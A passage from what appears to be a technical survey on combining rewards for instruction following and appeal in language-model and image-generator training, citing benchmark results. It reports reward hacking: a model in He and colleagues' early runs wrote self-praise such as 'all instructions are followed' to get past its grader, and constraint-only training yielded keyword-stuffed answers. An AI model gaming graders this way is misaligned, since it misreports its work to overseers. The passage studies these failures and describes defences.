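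Giving the length reward only to answers that were also correct worked better. With separate scaling, this gate raised accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. The gate made the effect of changing the weight on length more predictable.

This gate put correctness ahead of the length limit. If a user had asked for the limit, the gate would have helped the model ignore that instruction. The developer sets this priority by choosing which reward the model must earn before the other counts.

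### Rewarding constraints alone

Training can go wrong if the reward leaves out appeal and covers only requirements that a program can check. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* gives an example, in which GRPO training rewarded an already preference-tuned 8-billion-parameter model only for satisfying constraints.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
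| Constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraints and a preference score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The model got much better at following constraints, but its score on AlpacaEval 2 fell by more than a third. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and also required certain words and a length of at least 972 words. The output kept repeating the required words in bold and never solved the problem. When GPT-4.1 judged answers without seeing the constraints, it gave higher scores to the model from before this training.

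To correct this, the researchers brought back a preference reward model, but let its score S count only if the constraint reward V was above zero:

- V + 1 if S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if S is 7 or lower
- V alone if V is zero or lower

The combined reward recovered 84 percent of the loss on AlpacaEval 2, but lost more than half of the gain on IFEval and about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. The model with the combined reward had trained for only 1,100 steps, compared with 2,000 in the researchers' typical runs, so shorter training may explain some of the difference.

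The gate also fails to put instructions first, because an answer passes as soon as it earns any credit for constraints. Suppose each requirement is worth one point, and the preference model scores B above 7 and A below it. B then gets 2 + 1 = 3 and A gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the notice without the date scores higher. Requiring V to reach its maximum before S counts would prevent this, but it would give the model less guidance about quality on difficult requests.

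### Image generators tuned on several rewards

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, trained a conditioned generator on human choices from Pick-a-Pic. They added labels from four models to each pair: CLIP for the match with the prompt, an aesthetics predictor for beauty, and PickScore and HPSv2 for overall preference. The generator received the labels as words, such as "win tie". During training, they randomly hid some labels so that the easiest attribute would not dominate.

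The table compares several ways to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same amount of data. It shows how often each tuned model's images scored higher than the original model's.

| Training | Aesthetics | Match with prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 62.6% | 60.4% |
| DPO, only pairs without conflicts | 84.1% | 62.8% |
| Conditioned, random pairs | 91.8% | 57.6% |
| DPO, only pairs with conflicts | 57.0% | 56.4% |
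| Conditioned, only pairs with conflicts | 83.2% | 56.0% |

Conditioning greatly improved aesthetics but did less for prompt match than ordinary DPO. Jang and colleagues describe this as a natural trade-off. They got the best prompt match from a form of Pareto selection, in which they discarded the 82 percent of pairs where the verdicts conflicted and ran ordinary DPO on the rest. A developer who cares most about prompt fidelity and has enough data might start with this method.

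The conditioned model lets users change the balance later. Asking for a win only on aesthetics raised the aesthetic win rate to 95.8 percent and lowered the prompt-match win rate to 49.3 percent. Jang and colleagues also tried asking for a tie on aesthetics during the first 25 steps of generation, when the layout takes shape, and a win during the last 25. This gave win rates of 90.6 percent for aesthetics and 59.6 percent for prompt match. Without hiding outcomes during training, the prompt-match figure fell to 49.2 percent. All these results come from automatic scorers, including the ones that supplied the training verdicts.

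Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, used Pareto fronts as targets. For each prompt, they generated 50 images, scored them with four reward models, and kept the scores that no other image dominated. These scores form the front, so the target reflects what is achievable for that prompt. During training, they matched new, dominated images to points on the front in a way that kept the total squared distance small, then adjusted the generator to reduce that distance.

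They compared this method with weighted sums of the same four rewards. As in the mathematics experiment, changing the weights had little effect. With equal weights, 83 percent of images scored higher than the original model's on HPS, one of the preference models. Cutting the weight on HPS from a quarter to a tenth lowered this only to 80 percent.

With the Pareto method, 48 percent of images scored higher than the original model's on both of the rewards that Ba and colleagues consider most reliable, compared with 26 to 30 percent for the weighted sums. Ten annotators who considered prompt fidelity and visual appeal preferred the Pareto method's images to the original model's 76 percent of the time. Their preferences combine the two criteria, so they don't show whether fidelity improved.

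The separate scores were mixed. Ba and colleagues used two measures of how well an image matches its prompt. On ICT, their own measure, the tuned model won 56 percent of comparisons with the original. On CLIP it won only 44 percent, although its average CLIP score went up.

Part of the procedure may weaken instruction following. A developer who ranks reward models by how well they predict holistic labels may end up removing one that is good at recognizing whether an image fits the prompt. Ba and colleagues call a reward model weak if it is poor at predicting people's overall preferences. They use GPT-4o to detect damaged images during training and remove weak reward models that seem responsible. CLIP counts as weak, with an accuracy of 60 percent. But in Guo and colleagues' test with requests for unattractive pictures, CLIP identified the image that fitted the prompt 91 percent of the time,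 far more often than most preference models.

### Checks on a combined reward

A developer needs to know how often the grader passes requirements that an answer missed, and how often it fails requirements that the answer met. Under a strict gate, where an answer must pass every requirement, a grader that wrongly fails 5 percent of met requirements will pass only about 60 percent of the answers that meet all ten requirements. He et al. trained a grader on expert judgements and raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. But a grader with a good average could still get one requirement wrong almost every time.

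Wrong passes are more dangerous if a model can learn to cause them. Suppose the grader misses the absent date in 20 percent of notices like B. Each of these gets 18 points from the gate, so B averages 3.6 and A is still ahead with 14. But if a certain phrase gets past the grader every time, training will teach the model to use it. In early runs by He and colleagues, the model added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. They retrained the grader and added a criterion against such self-praise.

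Developers can test for this by planting errors, as suggested earlier for human raters. *MetaRubric* (2026) runs this kind of test by removing the evidence that a criterion requires and checking whether the answer still gets credit. Yu and colleagues try to prevent the problem by having a language model extract a value from the answer without seeing the correct value. A program then compares the two. For the notice, the model would report the closing date it found, and if the date were missing, it would have no correct date to copy.

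With a weighted sum, the developer can read the exchange rate between instruction following and appeal from the weights, but should also check whether several minor criteria can together outweigh a major one. For a gate, the relevant figure is the failure rate that training will tolerate, such as the 22 and 33 percent calculated above. If rewards are scaled separately, the developer has to measure the exchange rate on real groups of answers. With an implicit rubric, the developer can score the same notice with and without the date, then make the undated version more appealing until the scores are equal.

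**Conflict prompts.** The audits described earlier apply to combined rewards too. Jang and colleagues and Ba and colleagues report results from general collections of prompts, which give little evidence about what happens when someone asks for a blurred or badly lit picture. A conditioned generator might handle such a request well if the user could ask for a win on prompt match and a loss on aesthetics, but nobody seems to have tried this.
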